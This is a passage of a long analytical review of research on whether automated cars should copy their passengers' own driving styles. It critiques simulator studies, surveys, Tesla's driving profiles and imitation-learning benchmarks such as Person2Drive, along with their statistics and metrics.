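If we standardise over both conditions, the average speed is 118 km/h and the average headway is 1.6 s. Driver A's manual drive becomes (1.18, −1.26), which is fast with a short headway, and the automated drive becomes (−0.78, 0.63), which is slow with a long headway. These point in almost opposite directions, as do driver B's. Yet A drives faster than B and also wants a faster automated car than B does. The opposite directions show only that both drivers moved from one side of the shared average to the other. The line relating preferred style to own style has a slope of 1 and an offset.

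If we standardise each condition separately, A is the faster driver with the shorter gap in both conditions, and the cosine is 1. The same data can therefore produce nearly opposite results depending on how we standardise them.

Shah and colleagues don't say which method they used, but they sorted manual and automated drives into groups separately, so they may have standardised them separately too. In that case a negative value would mean more, but it still wouldn't establish an inverse relationship. If manual and automated driving were unrelated, about half the values would be negative anyway. The researchers say only that "most" were, and even ten or more out of 14 would fall on the same side by chance about 18% of the time. The cosine also combines all four measures, so lane position could make it negative even if faster drivers wanted faster cars. Plotting each person's automated speed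 against their manual speed, and doing the same for headway, would be more informative.

### What people chose and what the software did

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the automated drives reflect the controller as well as the settings. According to the paper's text, participants could adjust speed, acceleration, lane changes, overtaking and following distance. But the screen pictured in the paper has only three settings for overtaking: how far behind a slower car the automated car starts to overtake, how much lateral acceleration it uses, and how far past the other car it moves back.

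None of these settings controls how closely the car keeps to the lane centre. The software probably steers in much the same way for everybody, whereas people drift a little. A controller also makes fewer small pedal corrections than a person. The automated drives might therefore have been smoother and more centred even if participants had chosen their settings at random.

Speed and headway are probably better indicators of preferences, but the software affects them too. In an earlier version of the system, the car began to overtake 2.0 s behind the slower car even on the sportiest preset. A person who usually closes to 1.0 s before pulling out would have a longer average headway in the automated car without choosing it.

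The researchers could check this by running the car along the route at its most defensive and sportiest settings, without anyone adjusting them during the drive. If the car at its sportiest setting were still slower and smoother than a participant's manual drive, that person couldn't have chosen their own style, and the difference would come from the system.

Shah and colleagues also had everyone drive manually first, so that participants would know the simulated road before using the automated system. But participants were still getting used to the simulator when their manual driving was recorded, which may have made their driving rougher. Half of them could have started with the automated ride instead.

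The paper contains no significance tests, but the direction of the differences is probably not due to chance, because the researchers describe the shifts as consistent across participants. If all 14 people shifted the same way on a measure, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 8,000. The paper's text gives no average differences in km/h or seconds, so we don't know how much slower people wanted the car to drive, and a developer would need that figure.

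### Three presets that nobody kept

The settings people chose are better evidence of what they want than the resulting drives, and an earlier study by the same group reported those settings. Shah and colleagues attribute the system's three presets, and the first test of them, to a 2019 journal article by Trende and others, but the journal volume they cite contains no such article. The group published *Personalized user profiles for autonomous vehicles* in 2019, but it is a short proposal for a system with adjustable styles, with two simulator studies still planned. The results Trende and colleagues published in 2023 fit the description best, although they concern rural roads, not motorways.

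Trende and colleagues first recorded 25 people following and overtaking other cars, and used these drives to define the presets and the limits of the adjustable settings. Eleven people then took two automated rides of about 15 minutes each. They could pick a preset at the start and change individual settings during the ride. The first screen had settings for speed, headway and lateral acceleration, and the second added two for overtaking.

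All eleven chose "Relaxed". These are the presets and the average settings people ended up with:

| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | End of first ride | End of second ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headway when following | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Lateral acceleration parameter | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| Headway at which overtaking begins | 3.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | Not adjustable | 3.4 s |
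| Distance before moving back | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | Not adjustable | 15 m |

On average, people wanted the car to pull out almost as early as it does in the defensive preset, move sideways as briskly as in the sporty one, and move back sooner than in the relaxed one. This is a sensible way to overtake, but none of the presets combines these settings. Trende and colleagues infer that the original values may not have felt safe enough. That fits the earlier start, but not the higher lateral acceleration or the shorter distance before moving back. Their discussion lists that distance among the settings people increased, although their results show that people reduced it by a quarter.

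The eleven people also differed more on some settings than on others. Headways had a standard deviation of nearly 0.4 s, about as large as the step from "Relaxed" to "Defensive", so one default would not have suited everyone. The lateral acceleration parameter had a standard deviation of only 0.08 to 0.10. This may be because people shared a taste for brisk lane changes, or because many reached the setting's upper limit.

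The choice of preset is less informative. In a questionnaire before the rides, participants had described themselves as relaxed drivers, with average scores of 4.83 for relaxed, 1.99 for defensive and 1.64 for sporty. Trende and colleagues see a correlation between these answers and the chosen preset, but a correlation can't be calculated when everybody chooses the same preset. "Relaxed" is also the most attractive of the three names for a ride. Researchers could use neutral labels, such as letters, to find out whether people were choosing the driving style or its name.

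#### Did people settle on a style?

Trende and colleagues report that eight of the eleven participants found a suitable set of values with each screen. They averaged the times at which each person last changed each setting, and counted the person as settled if that average was at least two minutes before the end of the ride. This test is lenient, because someone who last changed four settings at six minutes but was still changing the fifth at the end of a 15-minute ride would average 7.8 minutes, well below the 13-minute cutoff.

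Average headway also fell from 1.8 s to 1.6 s between the two rides, so people who had stopped adjusting may not have found a lasting preference. Both screens were new to them, and they changed each setting four or five times on average. They may also have stopped once the ride was good enough. If so, the preset they started from would influence their final settings. Researchers could test this by starting half the participants from the defensive preset and half from the sporty one. If both groups ended up with similar settings, those would be a good measure of what people want.

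The car's initial settings matter because many owners won't change them much. Ten of the eleven participants preferred the screen with more settings, but Trende and colleagues expect people with little interest in technology to want fewer. They suggest offering presets as a starting point. In *Investigation of Personality Traits and Driving Styles for Individualization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Brück, Niermann and colleagues propose setting up the car using what is already known about the passenger. Recordings of the passenger's manual driving could be used this way even if they predict preferences only roughly, because the passenger can adjust the settings afterward.

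### One setting in seconds

Studying a single setting makes it easier to tell people's choices apart from the effects of the software. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) did this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen distance, or headway, from the car ahead. In a simulator, 28 people first drove manually, then set the headway they preferred, and finally chose from three fixed options.

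People generally set the car to a longer headway than they kept when driving themselves, although this depended on their driving style. This is clearer evidence for an offset than the drives Shah and colleagues compared, because both values are headways in seconds and participants set one of them directly.

The difference between the headway people set for the car and the one they kept when driving manually also depended on how closely they followed when driving manually. This would fit a slope below 1, where a one-second difference in manual headway goes with less than a one-second difference in the headway set for the car. But errors in measuring manual headway could produce the same pattern.

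Saljoqi and colleagues also found that trust rose as people used the system, but that they felt less safe when none of the available settings matched the headway they wanted. Offering only a few settings can therefore make people feel less safe, even if one is fairly close to their preference.

### Profiles in production cars

Tesla's driver assistance offers more than the usual choice of following distances. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the US owner's manual, lists five profiles:

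| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes |

Drivers switch profiles with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and the car remembers each driver's choice. The available profiles vary by market, and in June 2026 the Australian outlet The Driven listed only the four from Sloth to Hurry. Version 15 of the software changes how the profiles handle speed. It reached the first American customers in November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). All of this is Level 2 automation, so the people choosing a profile are still supervising the car.

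Tesla used to allow finer adjustment. An older version of its manual describes three profiles and a separate setting for the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel now selects a profile instead of a precise speed. In the test described in Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the car drove 5 to 10 mph above the limit in the Standard profile. The Swedish transport authority objects to this kind of speeding and wants the EU to withhold approval until Tesla disables it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'*.

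Each profile combines speed with lane changes, so a driver who wants to go fast but stay in lane has no suitable option. The participants in Trende's study who mixed defensive and sporty settings would have had the same difficulty. The car now also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles, according to the version 15 release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Some people might therefore choose Hurry mainly to get fewer warnings, rather than for how it drives.

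There seem to be no published figures on how often drivers use each profile. Teslascope's *Update Rollout* (2026), a page that tracks software on owners' cars, reports that drivers used the system on 65.9% of recorded drives with one June 2026 version, but doesn't break this down by profile.

Such figures would need careful interpretation, because people often keep a product's default setting. The default is Standard in the older manual and Sloth in the newer one. If many drivers now use Sloth, they may like slow driving or may never have changed the setting. Tesla could learn more from the drivers who switched away from each default, and compare their choices with how fast they drive the same roads by hand.

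## What people believe about their driving, and why passengers may want something else

The settings people choose in an adjustable car don't show how those choices relate to the way they think they drive. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian (2021) surveyed 352 people recruited through social media, a survey website and university e-mails. Respondents answered questions about their own speed, following distance, lane changes, braking and overtaking, then similar questions about a self-driving car carrying them. They didn't drive or ride in a car for the study, so the survey compares how people think they drive with how they expect to want a self-driving car to drive.

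Each answer scored 0 if it was cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive. For highway speed, for example, driving more than 5 mph below the limit scored 0, staying within 5 mph of it scored 0.5, and exceeding it by more than 5 mph scored 1. The average over six questions was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the way they wanted an automated car to drive (p < .001).

This gap of 0.10 adds up to 0.6 points over the six questions, or slightly more than one step on one question. A typical respondent might say they speed on the highway, but want the car to keep to the limit there and otherwise drive much as they do. Craig and Nojoumian report only a combined score for all the behaviours, so the gap could equally come from following distance or braking.

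They conclude that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving, but they compare average scores rather than counting how many people wanted this. If the differences between each person's two scores are roughly normally distributed, the published standard deviations imply that about 66% of respondents wanted a more cautious car if the two scores are uncorrelated, and about 72% if they correlate at .5. So a sizeable minority probably wanted a car that drives at least as aggressively as they believe they do.

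Craig and Nojoumian also claim that the car people want is relative to their own driving, so that someone who scores 0.5 might want a car that scores 0.4. Their evidence is that men, compared with women, described their own driving as more aggressive and wanted a more aggressive car. Men scored 0.497 for themselves and 0.439 for the car, while women scored 0.470 and 0.336. The gap between men and women was only 0.03 for their own driving but 0.10 for the car they wanted. The first gap can hardly explain one more than three times as large, so something else must separate the two groups. Correlating each person's two scores would test the claim directly, but the researchers analysed the scores as if they came from different people.

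### How much depends on trust

Trust in the technology may be one reason passengers want something else. Respondents who distrusted self-driving cars, or were neutral about them, wanted a car that drove significantly more cautiously than they did. Among those who trusted the cars at least somewhat, the difference was not significant. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do, but the result doesn't establish that, because a smaller difference could still exist.

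*Should my automated car drive as I do?*, the French survey by Delmas and colleagues, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. On motorways, people said they would drive at 118 km/h on average and wanted the car to drive at 114 km/h. On secondary roads the speeds were 79 and 76 km/h. The researchers fitted this line, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

car's speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

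People with the lowest trust wanted the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they would drive, while people with the highest trust wanted almost their own speed. Based on the published figures, the estimate for the most trusting people could be off by about 2 km/h either way. Trust explained 15% of the variation in the gap between people's own speed and the speed they wanted from the car, so the gap still varied a lot among people with equal trust.

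The published standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of the slope, using a standard identity:

slope = (variance of own + variance of preferred − variance of the difference) / (2 × variance of own)

On motorways, the standard deviation was 7.0 km/h for the speed people said they drive and 10.5 km/h for the speed they wanted from the car. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averaged 9.4 km/h over the four combinations of weather and traffic, and it can't be larger than that for the combined data. The slope of wanted speed against reported speed is therefore at least (49 + 110 − 89) / (2 × 49), or about 0.7. Someone who claims to drive 10 km/h faster than another person would, on average, want a car that goes at least 7 km/h faster than the other person's. Secondary roads give about the same slope. This is some support for personalisation, although the slope is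 based on how people believe they drive.

In both surveys, people differed more in what they wanted from the car than in how they said they drive. That would make sense if what they wanted depended on how much they trust the car as well as on how they drive.

#### A follow-up in three regions

Tolbert (2022), in *Analysis of Driving Behaviors and Relevant Driving Preferences Regarding Self-Driving Cars*, a master's thesis supervised by Nojoumian, repeated the survey in a longer form with 157 people:

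| | Respondents | Own driving | Wanted car | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 0.409 | 0.386 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Germany | 64 | 0.467 | 0.364 | 0.10 |
| Central America | 41 | 0.387 | 0.249 | 0.14 |

The American result only weakly replicates the first survey. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the true gap among Americans could be from about −0.05 to 0.09. The Central Americans, who wanted the most cautious car, also had the least trust in a car's ability to carry out driving manoeuvres. In the whole sample, women trusted the technology less than men did, and this difference came mainly from the German respondents. It could help explain why women in the first survey wanted such a cautious car, although Tolbert found no significant difference between the styles men and women wanted.

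Tolbert also checked whether the questions about people's own driving measure a single trait. He used Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when people who give a high answer to one question also give high answers to the others, and near 0 when the answers are unrelated. For the questions about people's own driving away from highways, alpha was 0.31 in the United States, 0.17 in Central America and 0.06 in Germany. For the questions about the self-driving car on the same roads, it was between 0.68 and 0.81.

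Someone who admits to speeding may also leave long gaps or rarely change lanes. When people describe a car they have never ridden in, they seem to answer more from a general attitude, such as wanting it to be careful, than when they describe their own driving. A developer who set every aspect of the car's driving from a person's average score would probably get several of them wrong.

### Wanting one's own style and wanting something more cautious

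In the 2017 simulator study, people tended to prefer the style they believed was their own, with a correlation of .86. In the surveys, they wanted a more cautious style than the one they claimed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation doesn't change if everyone's preference shifts by the same amount. It can be high even when people want more caution than they believe they show. The simulator participants also had only four cars to choose from, so if someone wanted a slightly more cautious style than the one they believed was theirs, the same car would often have been the closest match to both styles.

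Survey respondents also described their own driving without having taken any rides, whereas simulator participants described theirs after the rides. If liking a cautious ride made participants think of it as their own style, they would have described their driving as more cautious, and the gap between the style they preferred and the style they believed they had would have disappeared.

The better people know their own driving, the more useful their self-descriptions are. On the German motorway, self-ratings agreed with the recorded style at τ = .49, while in the simulator, believed and actual style correlated at only .40. The difference is larger than it looks, because Kendall's τ is usually lower than an ordinary correlation for the same data. For normally distributed measurements, r = sin(πτ/2), so a τ of .49 corresponds to an r of about .70.

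The tasks explain at least part of the difference. After driving a real car, motorway drivers only had to say how calm or sporty they are in general. Simulator participants had to recognise one drive, made with unfamiliar controls, in altered scenery.

But even the motorway result shows only that sportier drivers know they are sportier than others. If everyone described themselves as one point calmer than they are, τ would stay the same, but the preferred style would then be further from people's recorded driving than from the style they claim. A developer who took the offset from a survey and applied it to recordings would add too little caution.

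### What each explanation predicts

People may want extra caution because they distrust the machine, because they aren't in control, or because they think they can drive fast safely but others can't. These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | With a human chauffeur | After many rides in the car | Who wants the most extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|
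| Distrust of the machine | No gap, or a smaller one | The gap shrinks | People who trust automation least |
| Lack of control | A similar gap | The gap persists | People who most like being in control |
| High opinion of one's own skill | A gap, unless the chauffeur seems as skilled | The gap shrinks if the car proves skilful | People who rate their own driving highest |

The results by trust favour the first row. If lack of control mattered much on its own, even people who trust the car completely should want it to drive more slowly than they do. In the French survey, they wanted it to drive hardly any slower. But they were imagining a Level 3 car, in which they could take over again, so they weren't giving up control entirely. The causation might also run the other way, if people who are nervous whenever someone else drives describe this as distrust of the technology.

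A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that people who speed themselves still think a machine ought to obey the law. Delmas and colleagues told respondents that neither they nor the car would be penalised for speeding, which removes the fear of fines but not this belief. If this explanation is right, the gap should be large for speed and small for behaviour that the law leaves to the driver, such as how early to move back after overtaking.

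#### Imagined drivers and imagined passengers

*The effect of perceived control on risk taking* (Horswill and McKenna, 1999) is the best-known test of the control explanation, though it did not involve automation. The researchers showed 96 drivers video simulations of traffic and told half to imagine driving the vehicle and half to imagine being passengers. Everyone then made choices about speed, following distance, overtaking, and how small a gap in traffic they would accept.

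The participants who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures, but with 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects on following distance or overtaking. A difference had to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Distrust of automation can't explain the effect on speed. Physical discomfort can't explain it directly either, because nobody felt the car brake or turn. The participants had presumably ridden with other people all their lives, and they still showed the difference. This is a reason to expect that at least some of the extra caution passengers want will last.

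It is less clear that lack of control explains why people set longer following distances for automated cars in the study by Saljoqi and colleagues. Either too few participants in the video experiment imagined being passengers to reveal such an effect, or people want longer gaps from a machine for another reason, such as doubt that it will brake in time.

The method has some support. *The development, validation, and application of a video-based technique* (1999) reports that people's speed choices in a video test were related to their involvement in speed-related accidents. But imagining being a passenger is different from being one. In an experiment on rural roads, 13 people drove a 180 km route, 10 rode along as passengers and 14 others judged the same places from video. The drivers gave the lowest risk ratings and the video observers the highest. The drivers' ratings fit the control explanation,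 but the video observers' ratings also suggest that roads look more dangerous on a screen than they feel from inside a car.

Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, found that people with a strong desire for control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps. If these people also dislike being passengers more than others do, the fastest drivers might want an automated vehicle to slow down the most relative to their own driving, and the slope relating preferred speed to own speed would fall below 1. This remains a guess, because Hammond and Horswill only studied people's choices as drivers.

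#### Most drivers think they are better than most drivers

In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank either their driving safety or their driving skill against others in their group. Among the Americans, 88% placed themselves in the safer half and 93% in the more skilful half. Among the Swedes, 77% and 69% did.

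Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the experiment online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with drivers in their own state. On a scale like the original, over 90% ranked themselves above the median for both safety and skill. When the researchers added an option for exactly average, which that scale lacked, 15% of people chose it for skill and 78% still placed themselves above it. *Comparative perceptions of driver ability a confirmation and expansion* similarly reports that up to 80% of 178 drivers rated themselves above average on qualities such as safety and consideration for others.

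Some of these people may be right. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* points out that accidents are spread very unevenly among drivers. If nine drivers out of ten have no accidents and the tenth has one, the average is 0.1, and 90% of them are safer than average. In real data sets, about 70% to 90% of drivers were. This is a good objection to surveys that ask people to compare themselves with "the average driver", but it doesn't apply to Svenson's participants, who gave their position in a ranking, because at most half of any group can rank in its safer half.

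People could all still be sincere, and even reasonable, if they rank themselves by different standards. One driver may think safety means keeping a long following distance, while another thinks it means reacting quickly. Koppel and colleagues made this more likely by also telling people to compare their "skill" in the question about safety.

People who believe they drive more safely than they do could, for that reason, prefer a more defensive style than the one the simulator recorded. But this belief can't explain the gap in the surveys, where people described both their own driving and how they wanted the car to drive. If respondents overstated how carefully they drive, the gap between their own driving and the cautious style they wanted is larger than the surveys show.

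Beliefs about skill are more promising here, because people who consider themselves skilful may feel entitled to drive faster. *Drivers' assessment of their own driving ability*, a study by the Swedish road research institute VTI, found that drivers who rated their skill higher drove faster and overtook more. How defensive they considered themselves had no such relation to how they drove, which is another reason not to set a car's style from a questionnaire. Someone who thinks 130 km/h is safe only because they react quickly has a reason to want any other driver, human or machine, to go slower. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate their own skill and the car's, then checking whether the difference predicts how much extra caution they want.

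#### The same driving by a person and by a machine

If passengers want caution because they distrust machines, caution should matter less to them when a person is driving. An experiment by Mühl and colleagues (2019) is relevant to this prediction. Tolbert cites it as evidence that people trust a machine less than a human who drives the same way.

Twenty-four students sat in the passenger seat of a driving simulator for four motorway rides. An experimenter sat behind the wheel. On two rides he pretended to drive, and on the other two he kept his hands off the wheel, but the same software controlled the car every time. On one ride of each kind the car drove defensively, starting to overtake 150 metres behind a slower car. On the other it drove in a sporty style and waited until it was 80 metres away. At the car's top speed of 130 km/h, those distances correspond to headways of about 4.2 and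 2.2 s. These were the average trust ratings:

| | Apparent human driver | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 5.69 | 4.75 |
| Sporty | 4.18 | 4.05 |

Trust was significantly higher with the apparent human driver. The defensive style raised trust by 1.5 points when a person seemed to be driving, but by only 0.7 when the machine was. If passengers liked defensive driving because they distrusted machines, it should have raised trust more when the machine was driving. Their preference therefore seems to come largely from being passengers. Before the rides, the students had described an ideal driver from a passenger's point of view. Of the qualities they named, 39% concerned anticipating what would happen on the road, followed by caution at 20%.

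This evidence is indirect because the students rated their trust rather than choosing a style. The two styles were the same for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether people wanted more caution than they use themselves. Of the 24 students, 13 described themselves as rather defensive drivers and only six as sporty, and many may have liked a style close to their own. Each ride lasted only a little over four minutes, and six students noticed at some point that the human and automated rides were similar.

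A smaller field test by the same researchers used a real automated car on public roads and found a similar difference in trust, 4.61 with a human driver against 4.30 with the automation. This result is harder to interpret because there were only eleven passengers and the human drove the route about half a minute faster. People trusted the faster ride more, perhaps because they accepted the speed from a human driver, or perhaps because the automated car's slow approach to curves and stop lines seemed unsure.

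### What changes with experience

Several studies suggest that trust grows with use. According to *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, drivers who repeatedly used a Level 3 motorway system came to trust it more, felt safer and less stressed, and watched the road less. In SAFER's *How do drivers change their behavior with increased experience of automated driving?*, eight people took two rides of about 40 km, a week apart. They relaxed and turned to other activities sooner on the second ride.

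If distrust causes the gap, these people should also have begun to accept a style closer to their own, but neither study measured which style they wanted. Growing trust alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone may stop worrying that the car will crash and still dislike being driven at 150 km/h.

The most direct evidence for the distrust explanation is that people in the study by Trende and colleagues chose a slightly shorter headway on their second automated ride. But the study had only eleven people, so the change could easily be chance, and the settings screen had also changed.

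Researchers could separate the effects of distrust and lack of control by having people set a speed and headway for an automated car and for what appears to be a human chauffeur. They could repeat this over several months and compare the settings with each person's own driving. If distrust matters, the settings for the automated car should gradually approach those for the chauffeur. If lack of control matters, the settings for both should stay more cautious than the person's own driving.

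Even if most owners come to want less cautious driving as they get used to their cars, the nervous ones may still want more caution than the rest. In two simulator studies a year apart, 28 people aged 20 to 72 continuously reported their discomfort during automated rides. Those who felt more uneasy in the first study tended to feel more uneasy in the second, with correlations between .62 and .82.

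## Systems trained to copy the passenger's own driving

Engineers who use machine learning to personalise automated driving have mostly not asked what passengers want. They record how people drive, train a system to reproduce it, and judge the system by how closely it matches. *Driving with A Thousand Faces* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), later renamed *Driving Like Yourself*, describes a detailed example called Person2Drive. It combines a dataset of individual drivers, a score for how similar two driving styles are, and a method for training a car to imitate one person.

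Fifty people drove simulated routes of about one kilometre with a gaming steering wheel and pedals, for 55 hours in total. Each person drove the same routes several times, which helps separate habits from one-off reactions. Many of the passenger studies recorded each person's driving only once.

### From recorded drives to a score

Dong and colleagues first turned each drive into a **style vector**, a list of ten numbers. They calculated many candidate indicators, such as overtakes per kilometre, how hard the driver accelerates, and time to collision (the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing), and kept the ten that differed most between drivers. A drive through a town would look timid next to one on a motorway, so they rescaled every indicator within each type of scenario, setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1.

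This selection is good for telling drivers apart, but the indicators that do this best aren't necessarily the ones passengers care about. For example, if nearly everyone steers roughly in the simulator, roughness won't distinguish drivers and may be left off the list, though a passenger would still feel it.

The next step compares two sets of drives, such as a person's own and those of the car trained to imitate them. The researchers use the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

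distance² = average similarity within the person's drives + average similarity within the car's drives − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The similarity of two drives is 1 if their style vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as the vectors become more different. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 within each set of drives and 0.8 between the two sets. The squared distance between the sets is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the distance is about 0.45. Comparing whole sets is more informative than comparing averages, because a driver who alternates between fast and slow can have the same average as one who always drives at medium speed.

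Finally, the researchers convert the distance into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + distance)

In the example, the score is 0.69. Identical sets score 1, and completely different sets still score about 0.41 because the distance can't exceed √2 with this kind of similarity. A score of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean "69% similar".

Dong and colleagues start with an existing model trained on general driving data. At each moment it generates 20 possible paths and picks the one with the highest confidence score. A second, much smaller network learns to estimate the ten style numbers from a path. Fine-tuning reduces the squared differences between this network's estimates for all 20 paths and the numbers for what the person did in the same situation, along with the ordinary error in the predicted path.

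Training on one person's driving changes only the part of the model that predicts the path. The parts that interpret the camera and other sensor data stay the same, so a few hours of that person's driving can't make the car worse at detecting other vehicles. Matching the style numbers also lets the car take a somewhat different path from the person's, as long as the driving style is the same.

### How close the copies come

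These are the scores Dong and colleagues report, with the distances that follow from them:

| | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Drives by the same person | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| Car trained with the style reward | 0.7055 | 0.42 |
| Car trained by behaviour cloning | 0.6811 | 0.47 |
| Drives by different people | 0.681 | 0.47 |
| Car trained by preference learning | 0.6796 | 0.47 |
| Car trained by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.6591 | 0.52 |

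The style reward produced the best copy. If the human and machine scores are comparable, that copy was only slightly more like its driver than another person was. It scored 0.7055, compared with 0.681 for a stranger and 0.941 for the driver, so it closed about 9% of the gap between them. Behaviour cloning closed almost none of the gap, and the other two methods scored slightly worse than a stranger.

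Some of the remaining distance may be unrelated to individual style, because the car could drive in mechanical ways that no human does. The researchers could check this by comparing each trained car with all the drivers. If a car drove more like the person whose drives it was trained on than like the others, it would have learned some of that person's style despite its low score.

The base model also limited what the training could achieve. It couldn't reliably finish the routes, so the researchers added safety rules, including one that brakes whenever the car ahead is less than six metres away or a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. They acknowledge that these rules suppress personal style.

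People also drive differently on different roads. In an earlier version of the paper, with 30 drivers, drives by the same person in different scenes scored between 0.60 and 0.73, compared with 0.65 for drives by different people. A car trained on someone's daily commute may therefore learn little about how that person drives elsewhere. *DriveDNA*, a dataset of everyday driving, addresses the related problem that a system can recognise drivers by their vehicle or route without learning their style. Person2Drive largely avoids this problem by having everyone drive the same routes in a simulator.

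### A perfect score and an unhappy passenger

Dong and colleagues score every method by how closely the car matches the person's own driving. Even if the copies were much better, these scores wouldn't show whether passengers want them.

Suppose a driver approaches red lights at 50 km/h and always starts braking 40 metres before the line, but as a passenger she would like the car to start at 60 metres. For simplicity, the only style indicator is the distance from the line at which braking starts, which ranges from 20 to 70 metres among the drivers in her group. The similarity of two drives is exp(−d² / 0.32), where d is the difference between their distances after rescaling that range to 0–1.

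| | Starts braking | Steady deceleration needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of her driving | 40 m | 2.4 m/s² | 1.00 |
| The car she wants | 60 m | 1.6 m/s² | 0.53 |
| A much harsher car | 20 m | 4.8 m/s² | 0.53 |

The exact copy of her driving gets a perfect score, though she finds its braking too abrupt. The car she wants gets the same score as one that brakes three times as hard, because the score measures the size of a difference from her driving but not its direction. If the car had started out braking at 60 metres, training it for a higher score would have made her ride worse. A preference-learning method that learned exactly what she wants would also score lower than one that copied her.

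Dong and colleagues also collected people's judgements. In two comparisons, 50 people chose the personalised car over the baseline by 76% to 24% and by 72% to 28%. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the researchers don't say what they asked. Participants may have judged which car drove more like a particular person, which drove better, or which they would rather use. The researchers also don't say whether participants watched recordings or rode in the simulator.

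If participants judged similarity, their answers only confirm that the training made the car more like the driver, which the score already measures. If they judged preference, the result is more relevant, but they may have preferred the personalised car because it made fewer mistakes. In the earlier version of the paper, fine-tuning raised the car's driving score, a general measure of ability, from 58 to 73 out of 100. As in Sun's study, an equally competent car that imitated someone else would have helped to separate style from competence.

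The dataset's public page, *Person2Drive*, lists style similarity, path prediction and driving performance among the intended evaluations, but not passengers' opinions of the ride. A developer who uses the benchmark as intended could therefore keep improving the scores without finding out whether passengers like the ride.

### When "preference" means past driving

Other projects measure success in much the same way, and some call a person's recorded driving a preference. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 clips of real traffic as aggressive, normal or conservative, using rules about speed, gaps and similar measures, and a model that interprets video. They call the labels driving preferences, but the labels describe what the driver did. They write on the project's website that users increasingly expect automated cars "to drive like them".

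For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded thirty people driving in twenty simulated scenarios. They then used a method they call preference alignment, which rewards the system for acting as the driver did. In their user studies, people recognised the resulting behaviour as each driver's own style. This is evidence that the system copies drivers well, but people can recognise a style without liking it, as the sensation seekers in the second Leeds experiment showed.

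Wang and colleagues also train the system to behave differently for drivers whose driving has little in common. This helps people recognise the copies. But if passengers' preferences vary less than their driving does, as several of the simulator studies suggest, this training makes the cars drive more differently from one another than passengers would want.

Liu and colleagues also use preference learning in an unusual sense in STAGE, the system with an aggressiveness slider. Their model learns to predict which of two actions is more aggressive. The training labels come from a hand-written rule, not from people choosing which action they would rather experience as a passenger. The rule gives points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for closeness to that vehicle and deviation from the lane.

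To test the system, Liu and colleagues calculated how aggressive a recorded human drive was from moment to moment, fed these values into the model, and checked whether the car's aggressiveness rose and fell with the human's. The test shows that the slider works but not where passengers would set it, and the researchers reported no passenger ratings. They also found that the same setting can look more aggressive on some roads than on others, so a user might have to keep adjusting it.

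#### Why a familiar style is a reasonable guess

Liu and colleagues have a sensible reason for expecting people to want a car that drives the way they do. In Level 2 automation, a person has to supervise the car, and they can check it more easily and are less likely to take over unnecessarily if it drives much as they would.

In several simulator studies, people trusted or liked a car more when it drove roughly as they do, which gives some support to copying the passenger's driving. When developers don't know what a passenger wants, copying that passenger may also be a better guess than copying a stranger. Developers can score how closely a system matches a person's driving across thousands of simulated drives overnight, while a study with passengers takes weeks. This score is a good measure when the goal is imitation, for example to fill a simulator with realistic human traffic.

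But most of this supports a style that is familiar enough, not necessarily an exact copy. Liu and colleagues cite the companion paper to the German motorway study, which concluded that people prefer a car that behaves much as they do *or more defensively*. A car somewhat more cautious than its passenger would fit that conclusion but would score worse on closeness.

### Copying first and shifting afterwards

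Copying could still be useful as a first step, if the developer then makes the copy more cautious or more aggressive to suit the passenger. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this. They first had 30 people each drive for ten minutes on a highway with light traffic in a motion simulator. Four of the 30 were professional drivers, who also demonstrated a cautious and an aggressive style.

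A neural network learned to represent each driver by three numbers and to predict from them the driver's speed, following distance and timing of lane changes. Conventional controllers then carried out the manoeuvres, so the developer could enforce safe gaps and smooth lane changes.

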